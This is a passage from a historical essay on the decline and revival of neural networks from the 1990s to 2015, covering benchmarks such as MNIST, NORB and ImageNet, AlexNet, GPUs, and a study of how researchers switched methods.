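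Each man lost the bet he had proposed, because the theory had not arrived by 2000 and people were still using the networks in 2005. Hinton concludes that the real obstacle was practical: computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small. He was not neutral, and he was speaking after neural networks had begun to succeed. His explanation covers why deep networks disappointed in the 1990s, but not why so many researchers treated the lack of a theory as a reason to abandon them.

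Jackel's bet was worded on the assumption that big networks worked well on large datasets, and was only about whether anyone would find out why. Vapnik still held his objection after both deadlines had passed. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reported him challenging deep learning as *ad hoc*, by which time neural networks already dominated image recognition.

### How neglected neural networks were

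Researchers' preference for theory extended beyond SVMs. Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook, recalls in the podcast *Machine Learning* that speakers in the 1990s took care to describe their probabilistic methods as "principled", in contrast to the engineering of neural networks.

In 2000 the organisers of NIPS pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. This is the most quoted measure of the field's low standing, but it is weak evidence. The remark is known only second-hand, without the size of the correlation, and the submissions may have been weaker on average if the strongest researchers had already moved on. Still, it fits what people remember. The Deep Dojo history also quotes a laboratory head who, around that time, had to pressure students to work on neural networks because they feared that reviewers would reject their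 papers. If so, incentives kept people away even when they thought the direction was promising.

In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) concluded from citation data that connectionism became clearly dominant over symbolic AI again in the mid-1990s, just when neural networks were supposedly going out of favour. They searched the Web of Science database and found 106,278 connectionist publications, using terms such as "perceptron" and "artificial neural network", and 65,522 symbolic ones, using terms such as "expert system" and "logic programming". They then traced the ratio of cited publications in the two groups over time.

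The two findings are compatible because the ratio compares neural networks with symbolic AI, which was in decline, rather than with kernel methods. No search term in either group refers to kernels or support vector machines, and Cardon and colleagues' map of the most cited authors places Vapnik on the connectionist side. The totals also include papers up to February 2018, so they don't show how many neural network papers appeared in any one year around 2000. Counts of papers by method, such as Koch and Peterson's, are more relevant to whether kernel methods displaced neural networks.

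The ratio does show that neural networks never came close to dying out. Hinton recalls that psychologists still used them as models of the mind and companies used them to detect credit card fraud, but that most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. Too few people were therefore trying to improve the method itself, and above all to train networks with many layers, and thousands of papers applying small networks to new problems could not make up for that.

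## Small image benchmarks and what they hid, 1993 to 2009

During the 1990s and 2000s, researchers usually judged whether neural networks or SVMs were better by comparing their scores on a shared dataset. AI researchers had not always settled arguments this way. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the practice to DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. For decades, DARPA had given a few famous laboratories large grants with little oversight. Its managers often lacked the expertise to assess the results, and one history that DARPA commissioned describes them watching speakers for signs of nervousness.

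In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Each team would run its program on recordings the team had not heard before. The team that got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings which sounds are likely to follow one another. Linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. The next year Wayne invited five more teams, and the statistical model beat the hand-written rules by a wide margin.

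Other parts of AI soon copied the format. Also in 1987, David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put online a collection of datasets that became the UCI repository. Anyone could now compare learning methods without waiting for an agency to hold a contest. Many of the datasets were tiny, and the best known describes 150 iris flowers.

Koch and Peterson base their history on archives, 45 interviews (some with the officials who introduced the contests) and about 90,000 papers that 14 leading AI venues published from 1993 to 2018. They searched the papers for keywords for five approaches and estimated how quickly new papers on each appeared. They found that approaches went in and out of fashion. Decision trees, which classify by asking a chain of questions, were popular in the early 1990s, as were Bayesian networks, which represent how some facts make others more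 probable. SVMs became very popular in the middle of the decade, and a newer family of Bayesian models rivalled them in the 2000s. Interest in neural networks declined around the turn of the century and rose sharply in 2013. The number of new papers on the other methods then stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

Koch and Peterson think so many families of methods could coexist because each was "reasonably competitive" on accuracy while data and computing power were scarce. Publication rates can't establish this because they measure how much attention a method received, so MNIST scores are a better check.

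### MNIST in counts

MNIST contains 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. Researchers at Bell Labs made it from digits collected by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's training digits came from census employees and its test digits from high-school students, whose writing was much harder to read, so the Bell Labs team mixed the two. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) dates the dataset to 1994 and its public release to 1998, while Koch and Peterson put its introduction in 1993.

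An error rate of 1% on MNIST means 100 misread digits. Most of the counts below come from a table of published error rates in Keysers (2007), *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*. The first LeNet-5 figure is the one AT&T published in 1998.

| Method | Year | Digits misread out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SVM without any knowledge of images | 1997 | about 140 |
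| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 95 |
| LeNet-5, trained on distorted copies as well | 1998 | 82 |
| SVM with some knowledge of images | 1998 | about 80 |
| Three smaller convolutional networks combined, trained on distorted copies as well | 1998 | about 70 |
| SVM by DeCoste and Schölkopf | 2002 | 56 |
| Convolutional network by Patrice Simard's group at Microsoft | 2003 | 42 |
| SVM by a group at Hitachi, with special preprocessing | 2003 | 42 |

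The leading SVMs had caught up because researchers built knowledge about images into them. DeCoste and Schölkopf (2002), in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines*, argued from practical experience that the best results require using what one knows about a problem, such as that a 3 shifted sideways is still a 3. They trained an SVM, made 13 shifted versions of each of its support vectors, and trained a second SVM on those. Simard's group used the same kind of knowledge on a larger scale. They warped each digit in a new random way on every pass through the training set, so the network trained on around 1,000 versions of each.

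The network misclassified 14 fewer digits than DeCoste and Schölkopf's SVM. On a fresh sample of 10,000 digits from the same source, each error count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about its square root. The 95% ranges are roughly 41 to 71 errors for the SVM and 29 to 55 for the network, which overlap.

Both methods were tested on the same images, so comparing them digit by digit gives a more sensitive test. Keysers lists the digits each method got wrong. Both missed 20, only the SVM missed another 36, and only the network missed another 22. If the methods were equally good, each of those 58 digits would be equally likely to be missed by either one, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √58, or about 7.6. The actual difference, 14, is 1.8 times that. Keysers also resampled the test set many times and estimated a 96% probability that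 the network was better.

That is weaker evidence than it would be from a single comparison, because many groups had been trying variants on these digits for years. Yadav and Bottou give a correction for repeated comparisons, and with only two it already requires a lead of 15 digits, one more than the network had. The Hitachi SVM also made as many errors as the network, so anyone who read the whole table would have called it a draw.

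There was also little room left for improvement. People misread an estimated 0.2% of such digits, or about 20 in 10,000, and some of the test images could equally be a 4 or a 9. Keysers points out that a simple program that stretched each test image to fit stored examples made only 54 errors. The best methods all had some special way of handling variation in pen strokes, which seemed to matter more than the choice of learning algorithm.

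Even after years of tuning on the same 10,000 test digits, MNIST was a reliable guide to which method read digits better after training on 60,000 examples. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 further test digits that Bell Labs had prepared but never distributed. Nearly every method did slightly worse on them, with LeNet-5's error rate rising from 0.82% to 1.08%, but the order of the methods hardly changed. MNIST's defect was that the task had become too easy to separate the methods.

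### NORB: a clear win that changed few minds

LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004), in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, set a harder task. They took 50 toys in five categories (animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars), painted them all the same green, and photographed them on a turntable with two cameras, from 324 directions and under six kinds of lighting. They trained each method on half of the toys and tested whether it could classify the other half. The dataset was called NORB, and its simplest version had 24,300 image pairs for training and as many for testing.

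The best SVM got 12.6% of the test images wrong and the best convolutional network 6.6%, a difference of more than 1,400 images. SVM training on full-size images did not finish in a manageable time, so the team used shrunken images or 95 summary numbers per pair. The team could not train SVMs at all on larger versions, which had up to 291,600 training pairs, but researchers had managed it by 2006. The lecture slides *Deep Learning* (LeCun, 2008) give error rates on the large version of 43.3% for an SVM and 7.8% for a convolutional network.

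Yet SVMs stayed in favour for years afterwards. We can only infer why NORB had so little effect, but sceptics had some respectable reasons to discount it. The team that reported the win included the inventor of convolutional networks and had designed the test itself. The team had also deliberately removed colour and texture, though it granted that practical systems were wise to use such clues and would eventually have to train on natural images. Vision researchers usually gave an SVM features computed by hand-designed rules, such as how strongly each patch of the image contains edges in various directions, rather than raw pixels, and the team did not test that combination.

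The number of test images was also misleading, because they showed only 25 toys. Each toy accounted for 4% of the test, so a method that mistook one truck for a car from every angle would lose four percentage points. The network's six-point lead was equivalent to classifying one and a half more toys correctly.

The results on the larger version of NORB are harder to explain away. A standard SVM compares each new image as a whole with stored images. Suppose an object has two parts and each can appear in any of 100 places. There are 10,000 arrangements, and the SVM may need a stored example near each one. A convolutional network detects each part separately and needs only 200 detectors, with shared weights. Random backgrounds multiply the arrangements further. NORB was therefore fair evidence that SVMs on raw images would fall behind as images became more varied and datasets grew. Defenders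 of SVMs could answer only that SVMs would keep up if given better features.

### Caltech-101: thirty pictures of each thing

Many vision researchers preferred Caltech-101, a collection of real photographs in 101 categories such as anchors, beavers and grand pianos. They usually trained on at most 30 photographs per category, about 3,000 in all. Neural networks did badly on this benchmark. In LeCun's slides, a convolutional network trained in the ordinary way classified only 20% of the test photographs correctly. The same design reached 54% when its filters were first trained on unlabeled images. A system with hand-designed edge filters and a simple classifier reached 59%.

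The usual recipe in 2008 was to compute fixed features, pool them over regions of the image and pass the result to a kernel classifier. LeCun conceded that this was "the only architecture that can work with 30 training samples/class". The designers of the features had already supplied most of the knowledge about images, so the classifier only had to learn how to combine those features. A convolutional network had to learn its filters from the same 30 photographs per class, and the one that won on NORB had 90,575 parameters to learn.

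Some of the failure came from the networks' design, not the amount of data. In one experiment, LeCun's group passed images through a layer of learned filters and then the usual sigmoid, and got 16% right. Replacing the sigmoid with the absolute value, which drops minus signs, raised this to 51%. Also adjusting for local contrast raised it to 58%, about level with the hand-designed system. Someone who read only the 20% score would have blamed neural networks in general, though changing one simple function might have closed much of the gap.

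### What a learning curve shows

A method with correct assumptions built in does well with few training examples because it has less to learn. The same assumptions may limit it when there are enough examples to learn something better. A score at one training set size therefore does not measure how much a method would gain from more data.

A *learning curve* plots a method's error rate against the number of training examples, so it shows how the method improves with more data. For example, two imaginary methods, A and B, might have error rates of 0.2 + 1/√n and 10/√n after training on n examples. A starts with good assumptions, but its error rate can never fall below 20%.

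| Training examples | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 225 | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| 900 | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| 2,025 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 10,000 | 21.0% | 10.0% |

Suppose method A beats method B by ten points on a benchmark with 900 training examples, and everyone adopts A. The benchmark's users could have trained both methods on a quarter of the examples as well, which needs no new data and little extra computing. They would have seen that going from 225 to 900 examples cut A's error by about three points and B's by 33. This is a strong hint that B would overtake A on a larger dataset, but only a hint, because B's error might stop falling just beyond 900 examples.

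AT&T's 1998 comparison had included such a curve for LeNet-5, trained on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits. The error was still falling at 60,000, and the researchers concluded that more data would help. They tested this by adding 540,000 distorted digits, which cut the network's errors from 95 to 82. They also predicted that the advantage of neural networks would grow with the size of training sets. But they reported only final scores for the SVMs, so readers could not compare the slopes. Simard's result in 2003 fitted the prediction, since his network had learned from millions of distorted digits. Keysers thought the network's only slight advantage was that it could use very large amounts of artificial data, because each pass through the training set could include new distortions. For readers interested in the future of the methods, that advantage should have mattered more than the 14 digits.

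Learning curves were common in the early years of machine learning. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's journal, wrote in favour of using various plots to judge a method by more than its accuracy. According to Koch and Peterson, tables of final scores later replaced most of these curves, which had encouraged researchers to invent methods that learn from few examples. A researcher looking for such methods would focus on the left end of the curve, where method A wins. To see the promise of neural networks, readers also had to care about the slope at the right end and believe that much larger datasets were coming.

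### The case for benchmarks

Unfashionable methods might have fared worse without shared tests. The linguists who despised hidden Markov models had to take them seriously after 1988. On MNIST, a convolutional network could match or beat the best SVMs at a time when reviewers were unenthusiastic about neural networks, and reviewers' tastes could not change its error rate. If anything, the field paid too little attention to its benchmarks in those years. Koch and Peterson note that mathematical theory and peer review still mattered alongside accuracy, and SVMs had the more attractive theory.

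Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advise locking a test set away after one use, but machine learning researchers put theirs online for everyone to reuse. He says this worked because the ranking of models tends to hold from one dataset to another, even though their scores do not. The order of popular models on a set of tiny pictures in ten categories largely matched their order on ImageNet, the far larger benchmark of the 2010s. Researchers also built a dataset that was similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as they could make it, and when they retrained the main models of the period on it, the models ranked in the same order.

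His evidence is good, but it comes mostly from comparing neural networks with one another, and the last test held the amount of data fixed. The ranking did change between families of methods. Convolutional networks were at the top with 60,000 training digits, but an ordinary one was far behind with 3,000 photographs. A ranking on a small benchmark is therefore least trustworthy when the methods differ in how much their designers built into them, as neural networks and hand-designed features did.

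Critics of benchmarks mostly worry that chasing a score narrows research. Hardt accepts this criticism, along with several others. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes how deep learning strengthened the effect, because nobody could see inside large networks and it became harder to judge them by anything except accuracy. That criticism fits the years after 2012 better than the years before. In the 2000s several families of methods were still flourishing, but the image benchmarks were too small or too easy to show which family had the most room to improve.

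*Position*, by Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez, proposes that researchers derive an observable prediction from an idea and test it with a modest experiment, instead of aiming for the top of a benchmark table. That approach would have suited this period well. In 2004, anyone with the simple version of NORB could have tested whether networks gain more from data than SVMs do by training both on 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 pairs of images and comparing how fast their errors fell.

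## The return of neural networks, 2004 to 2015

In 2004 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and several colleagues persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to fund a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. They wanted to find out how the brain learns to interpret what it sees and build machines that learn in a similar way. Hinton led the programme for ten years. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) lists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng among the programme's early members. In 2005 the group held its first summer school, a week in Toronto for 28 participants.

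CIFAR reportedly gave about $10 million over ten years. Spread over researchers at many universities, that could have paid for only a small part of their work, so they still depended on university posts and ordinary grants. The programme probably mattered more for bringing scattered researchers together and training newcomers. According to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, the institute renewed the programme in 2008 even though neural networks still had few results that outsiders admired. Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's students, recalls in Toronto Life that only about ten students worked in Hinton's laboratory in the early 2000s.

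### Training one layer at a time

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to avoid the vanishing gradient problem. They trained a *deep belief network* one layer at a time, without labels, so no error signal had to travel back through many layers.

Each layer was trained as part of a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, which has visible units v, such as black or white pixels, and hidden units h. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer do not connect. Given an image, hidden unit j switches on with probability σ(cⱼ + v₁w₁ⱼ + … + vₙwₙⱼ), where σ is the sigmoid, cⱼ is a bias, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j. The hidden units can then reconstruct the image using the same weights.

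1. Put in a training image and switch each hidden unit on or off at random, with the probability above.
2. Run the machine backwards to get a reconstruction, then forwards again from the reconstruction.
3. Adjust each weight by the learning rate times a difference: how often its pixel and hidden unit are on together with real images, minus how often they are with reconstructions. If these figures are 60% and 40% and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.02.
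4. When the reconstructions resemble the images, freeze the weights. Treat the hidden units' outputs as the data for another machine, and repeat.
5. Finally, use the labels to adjust all the layers together. Later researchers mostly did this with backpropagation.

By the last step, the layers nearest the input already detect useful features, so it matters less that only a weak error signal reaches them.

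On MNIST, without any built-in knowledge of images, the network misclassified 125 of the 10,000 test digits. The comparable SVM misclassified 140, and an ordinary neural network about 150. That lead is too small to have changed many minds on its own, but the method gave researchers a reason to try deep networks again and a way to train them.

### Graphics chips

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip built for video games, which need the same simple calculation done for many parts of the screen at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of multiplications and additions that do not depend on one another, so a GPU can do many of them at the same time. In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, which let programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics. Nvidia had weather simulation and oil exploration in mind, not neural networks, and investors disliked the expense.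 The company's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

In 2009, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng used graphics chips to cut the training time for a deep belief network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day.

The following year Dan Cireşan and colleagues, in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, used a GPU to train plain networks with two to nine hidden layers by ordinary backpropagation, without convolution or layer-by-layer training. They kept distorting the training digits in new ways. Their best network, which had five hidden layers, misread 35 MNIST digits, the fewest in any published result. Backpropagation could evidently train a fairly deep network from random weights, at least on digits, given a fast enough computer and enough examples. In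 2011 the group moved to convolutional networks and won a contest on recognizing German traffic signs, eventually identifying 99.46% of them correctly, compared with 98.84% for people.

### Speech came first

Speech recognisers still used hidden Markov models, as they had since the late 1980s. A simpler statistical model in each recogniser scored how well every short slice of sound matched each possible speech sound. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton used a deep belief network for this step and kept the rest of the system. Their system misidentified 23% of the speech sounds in a standard set of recorded sentences, fewer than earlier methods. Hinton's group had used CUDA for its speech work. He told about a thousand people at a conference to buy Nvidia's cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused.

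In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft reported a much larger gain. On recorded telephone conversations, a deep network lowered the share of wrongly recognised words from 27.4% to 18.5%. The next year researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly reported similar gains in all four groups. The three companies had their own recordings to test on and products that would benefit, so they had little reason to wait for academic opinion to change.

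Opinion among machine learning researchers was already shifting. *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011), a blog post about one of the field's main conferences, counted four sessions on neural networks and suggested that the networks were making a comeback. It also reported that Adam Coates and colleagues had done surprisingly well with single-layer networks, and that Andrew Saxe and colleagues had come close to the best results with certain convolutional networks whose weights were random and untrained. Given these results, a reader in 2011 could reasonably have doubted that depth, or even learning, made these networks perform well.

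### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet at Princeton in 2007 with little thought of neural networks. As a doctoral student she had made the image dataset Caltech-101 and noticed that recognition programs did better with larger and more varied collections, so she now wanted photographs of every kind of object people commonly meet. A mentor told her she had taken the idea way too far and the trick was to grow with her field. Jia Deng, the student who led the work with her, remembers people asking why anyone would attempt thousands of kinds of object when programs could not yet recognise one.

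Li took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and kept about 22,000 nouns for countable things. Her team collected candidate pictures from web searches, and people checked whether each picture showed the right object. Li had checked the Caltech-101 pictures herself, but she and Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years for the new collection. They turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and finished in about two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images.

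The main computer vision conference accepted the project only as a poster in 2009. To attract interest, Li started an annual contest with 1,000 of the project's categories and about 1.2 million training images. It first ran as a side event to PASCAL VOC, an established contest with 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images. Entries using SVMs won in 2010 and 2011. Fewer teams entered in the second year, and the winner barely improved on the previous result. Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right.

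### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 contest with a convolutional network, later called AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes the network's eight layers of trainable weights. The first applies 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, to an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Four more convolutional layers follow, then two layers of 4,096 units and an output layer with one unit per category. The network has 650,000 units. It has 60 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as LeNet-5, and more than nine-tenths of them are in the last three layers. Training took five to six days on two GPUs made for video games.

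The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The team's error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The team got 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also learned from the rest of ImageNet. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's images gave 16.4%. With either figure, the lead was roughly 10,000 of the contest's 100,000 test photographs, which was too large to dismiss as luck, unlike the small leads on MNIST. The runner-up did no better than the 2011 winner, so the older methods seemed to have stalled.

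Most of the design of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network was old. The digit reader of 1989 already had small filters with shared weights, layers that summarised neighbouring units, and backpropagation from labelled examples. LeCun's group had also trained on distorted copies of images in the 1990s. Krizhevsky and colleagues similarly cut shifted patches out of each photograph and mirrored them, which gave 2,048 versions of every image.

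The team ranked the *rectified linear unit* as the most important of the newer features in the network's design. It replaces the sigmoid with max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero. Its slope for a positive sum is 1, so the error signal does not shrink at each active unit as it did with the sigmoid. Networks with these units trained several times faster than networks with the usual S-shaped curves, and the team could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise. Hinton and Vinod Nair had used these units two years earlier.

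The other main novelty was *dropout*. During training, the program switches off each unit in two of the large layers with probability one half, choosing again for every image. Units then can't rely on particular other units being present, which reduces overfitting, though training takes about twice as many steps. The team also split the network across two GPUs, and the larger network this allowed lowered the error rate by 1.2 points. Making neighbouring filters compete lowered it by 1.2 points, and letting the summarised patches overlap lowered it by 0.3. These gains are small compared with the lead of 11 points. Most of the improvement probably came from size, data and the methods that made it feasible to train such a large network, although the team did not test each of these separately.

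Deep belief networks, which were trained one layer at a time, helped keep researchers interested in deep networks between 2006 and 2012. But AlexNet, the network that convinced vision researchers, did not use layer-by-layer training. It started with random weights and was trained by backpropagation alone.

### Schmidhuber's objection

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published a review of deep learning in *Nature* in 2015. Schmidhuber answered with *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*. He complained that the three, all funded by CIFAR, cited each other heavily and left out the field's founders. His main example was Alexey Ivakhnenko, who published working methods for training deep networks in 1965 and described an eight-layer network in 1971.

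Schmidhuber also objects that his own group's GPU-trained networks get too little credit, and the dates support him on this point. The group won four image contests between May 2011 and September 2012, all before AlexNet's ImageNet result, so AlexNet was not the first GPU-trained deep network to win a contest. Krizhevsky and colleagues acknowledged that their two-GPU design resembled one of Cireşan's.

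But the earlier contests involved Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, brain tissue under a microscope and dividing cancer cells. A vision researcher could accept all four results and still doubt that the method would work on ordinary photographs of a thousand kinds of object. These wins also make the CIFAR programme look less essential, since a group outside it was making rapid progress with a similar method.

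### How quickly researchers switched

Many vision researchers had been openly hostile to neural networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that reviewers for the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks and therefore, in the reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Jitendra Malik, a prominent sceptic, had told Hinton that only results on the real photographs vision researchers used would convince them.

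When Krizhevsky presented his results in Florence in October 2012, the audience was impressed but unsure how far they would generalise. Labelling a whole picture is easier than finding each object in it, and other groups might not repeat his success. Ross Girshick, Malik and others used PASCAL VOC to test whether the approach also worked for finding objects. They trained a network like AlexNet on ImageNet, adapted it to locate objects, and beat the previous best result by more than 30% in relative terms. By 2014 nearly all entries to the ImageNet contest used deep learning.

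Contest entries do not show whether individual researchers changed their minds, because newcomers may have replaced the old entrants. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) identified 5,359 researchers who had published at least one paper at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML between 2003 and 2012, and traced their papers at these conferences until 2022.

Each researcher had two scores for every year in which they published. *Persistence* was the similarity between that year's papers and the researcher's earlier ones. A language model converted titles and abstracts into lists of numbers, so that papers on related subjects got similar lists. The program drew random samples with equal numbers of old and new papers, and averaged the similarity over 1,000 draws. The average persistence score was 41 out of 100. *Impact* was the average citation percentile of the researcher's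 papers that year, among papers at the same conference in the same year.

The main analysis compares each researcher with the same researcher in other years. It controls for general year-to-year changes, the researcher's previous record, and the number, standing and familiarity of co-authors. Before 2013, persistence had almost no relation to impact. From 2013 on, the relation was negative, with a coefficient between −0.16 and −0.20 depending on the controls. The effect was modest: in the version with the most controls, papers ten points closer to a researcher's earlier work ranked about 1.8 percentiles lower in citations.

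By contrast, ten more points of persistence was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year after 2013. Staying with familiar work therefore kept output up while the influence of that work declined, which gives a researcher a sensible reason not to switch.

Bao and colleagues also estimate that the penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and then grew, reaching −0.28 in 2022. The yearly estimates are rough, and the early penalty could have been as large as the later average. But if the pattern is right, the first people to switch were not avoiding an immediate loss of citations.

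Bao and colleagues conclude that previously successful researchers, and those in large or long-standing teams, adapted more slowly. The evidence is stronger for output than for citations. Each extra paper in the previous year was associated with three to four more points of persistence, while ten more percentiles of citation rank were associated with less than a fifth of a point. But this analysis also compares the same researchers in different years over the whole twenty years, so it shows that they stayed closer to their earlier work after productive years, which does not quite show that eminent researchers resisted deep learning.

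The study did not randomly assign researchers to persist or switch, so it cannot establish that persisting reduced anyone's citations. Those who moved furthest may have had skills suited to the new methods, and others might not have gained by following them. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the more persistent ones published 0.84 more papers a year. Their papers ranked about one percentile lower, a difference that chance could easily explain.

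The result is also uncertain because many researchers stopped publishing at the two conferences. Of those in the sample, 1,398 published there in 2012 but only 588 in 2015. The penalty remains if we assume that the leavers would have kept their earlier citation rank, and vanishes under the implausible assumption that their later work had no impact at all. Someone who had trained neural networks since 2005 and carried on would also count as persistent, so persistence does not always mean loyalty to the old methods.

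### Did the standard of success change?

The growing popularity of deep learning could account for part of the citation penalty. Bao and colleagues found that the popularity of topics explained about a fifth of it, but they could not separate reviewers' preferences from the quality of the work. Dotan and Milli (2020) argue more broadly, in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, that a contest cannot by itself show that one type of model is better than another, because people must first agree that the contest matters. On their account, the field adopted neural networks together with the view that methods should be tested where data and compute are plentiful, which is where neural networks do best. They point out that this standard favours rich companies, requires a lot of energy and encourages the collection of personal data.

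In computer vision, the sceptics mostly changed their minds by a standard they already held. Most of the contest's entrants changed methods within two years. If they had needed a new standard first, they would probably have spent years arguing about whether ImageNet was a fair test. The speed isn't conclusive, since people also follow fashions quickly. But Li had designed the test without neural networks in mind, SVMs had won it twice, and the scoring stayed the same. Malik had also said beforehand what would persuade him. The network did well on PASCAL VOC too, an older and much smaller benchmark, although it had first been trained on ImageNet.

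Dotan and Milli are more convincing about other standards. Few vision researchers believed before 2012 that progress would come from much larger datasets, but many did afterwards. Researchers also became much less insistent on understanding how a system works. They may have given up less than it seemed, because the older systems were never well understood as a whole. Theory explained the algorithms but explained little about the hand-made features they relied on. Zachary Lipton, who entered graduate school just before deep learning took over, recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* that practitioners thought one good feature mattered more than any difference between algorithms.

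Researchers did not need to agree about theory to switch to neural networks. In a talk at NIPS in 2017, Ali Rahimi likened deep learning to alchemy. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. By then the hostility to neural networks had reversed, and The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* complains that it had become difficult to publish anything in the field that did not involve them.

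## Whether neural networks could have succeeded earlier

AlexNet's basic design dated from 1989. If somebody could have trained such a network in the late 1990s, disbelief in neural networks delayed the field by more than a decade. The delay caused by disbelief was much shorter if the necessary computers, photographs and techniques did not yet exist, because believers would have failed too.

### The 1989 network, retrained in 2022

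In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt one of the neural networks for reading handwritten digits that LeCun's group had published in 1989. The network had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to the same size. Training took about 90 seconds on his laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original three days. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

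He then added modern techniques one after another, keeping the network about the same size and giving it no new digits.

| Version of the network | Test digits misread out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| 1989 design | 82 |
| With a modern loss function | 87 |
| Also with a modern rule for adjusting weights | 72 |
| Also with training images shifted by up to a pixel | 43 |
| Also with dropout and rectified units | 32 |

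Modern techniques alone therefore cut the errors by about 60%. More than half of that gain came from shifting the images, and LeCun's group was already training on distorted digits by 1998. The full set of changes needed more passes through the data, which would have lengthened the 1989 training run from three days to almost twelve, slow but still feasible.

More data also helped. With 50,000 training digits, the 1989 design made 54 errors, and the modernised version made 24. Karpathy concluded that improving the system further in 1989 would eventually have required a bigger computer. His experiment is weak evidence about photographs, which are much harder to recognise than digits.

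### AlexNet on the computers of the 1990s

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the compute behind AlexNet in two ways. The first counts the arithmetic. Running one image through the network takes about 0.75 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition. Training on an image costs about three times as much as running it, and AlexNet made 90 passes through 1.2 million images:

0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 90 × 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

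The second calculation uses the hardware's speed and running time. Two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second, perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations in five and a half days at a third of that speed.

At its peak speed of 4 × 10⁸ operations a second, a good workstation of 1998 with two Intel Pentium Pro processors would have needed about 40 years to train AlexNet. The largest supercomputer of 1997, ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories, contained thousands of the same processors. TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers, lists it at 1.07 × 10¹² operations a second on a standard test. At that rate, it would have trained AlexNet in five to six days, about as long as the two graphics cards actually used.

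Few programs ran that fast. *The Performance of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* (Henry, Fay and colleagues, 1998) gives each processor's peak as 200 million operations a second, but a program that Sandia used to simulate shock waves ran at about 17 million per processor. At that efficiency, training AlexNet on ASCI Red would have taken nearly seven weeks. Neural networks would probably have run more efficiently, because training them consists largely of multiplying matrices, and hand-tuned code for that reached 86% of peak on a pair of processors.

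Dividing the work among processors would have been harder than doing the arithmetic. Each pair of processors had 128 megabytes of memory, while AlexNet's 60 million parameters fill 240 megabytes at four bytes each, so programmers would have had to split the network across machines that constantly exchanged results. Training also adjusted AlexNet's weights after every 128 images, too few to keep thousands of processors busy. According to OpenAI, the methods that eased this limit, such as processing far more images between adjustments, date to 2016 and 2017.

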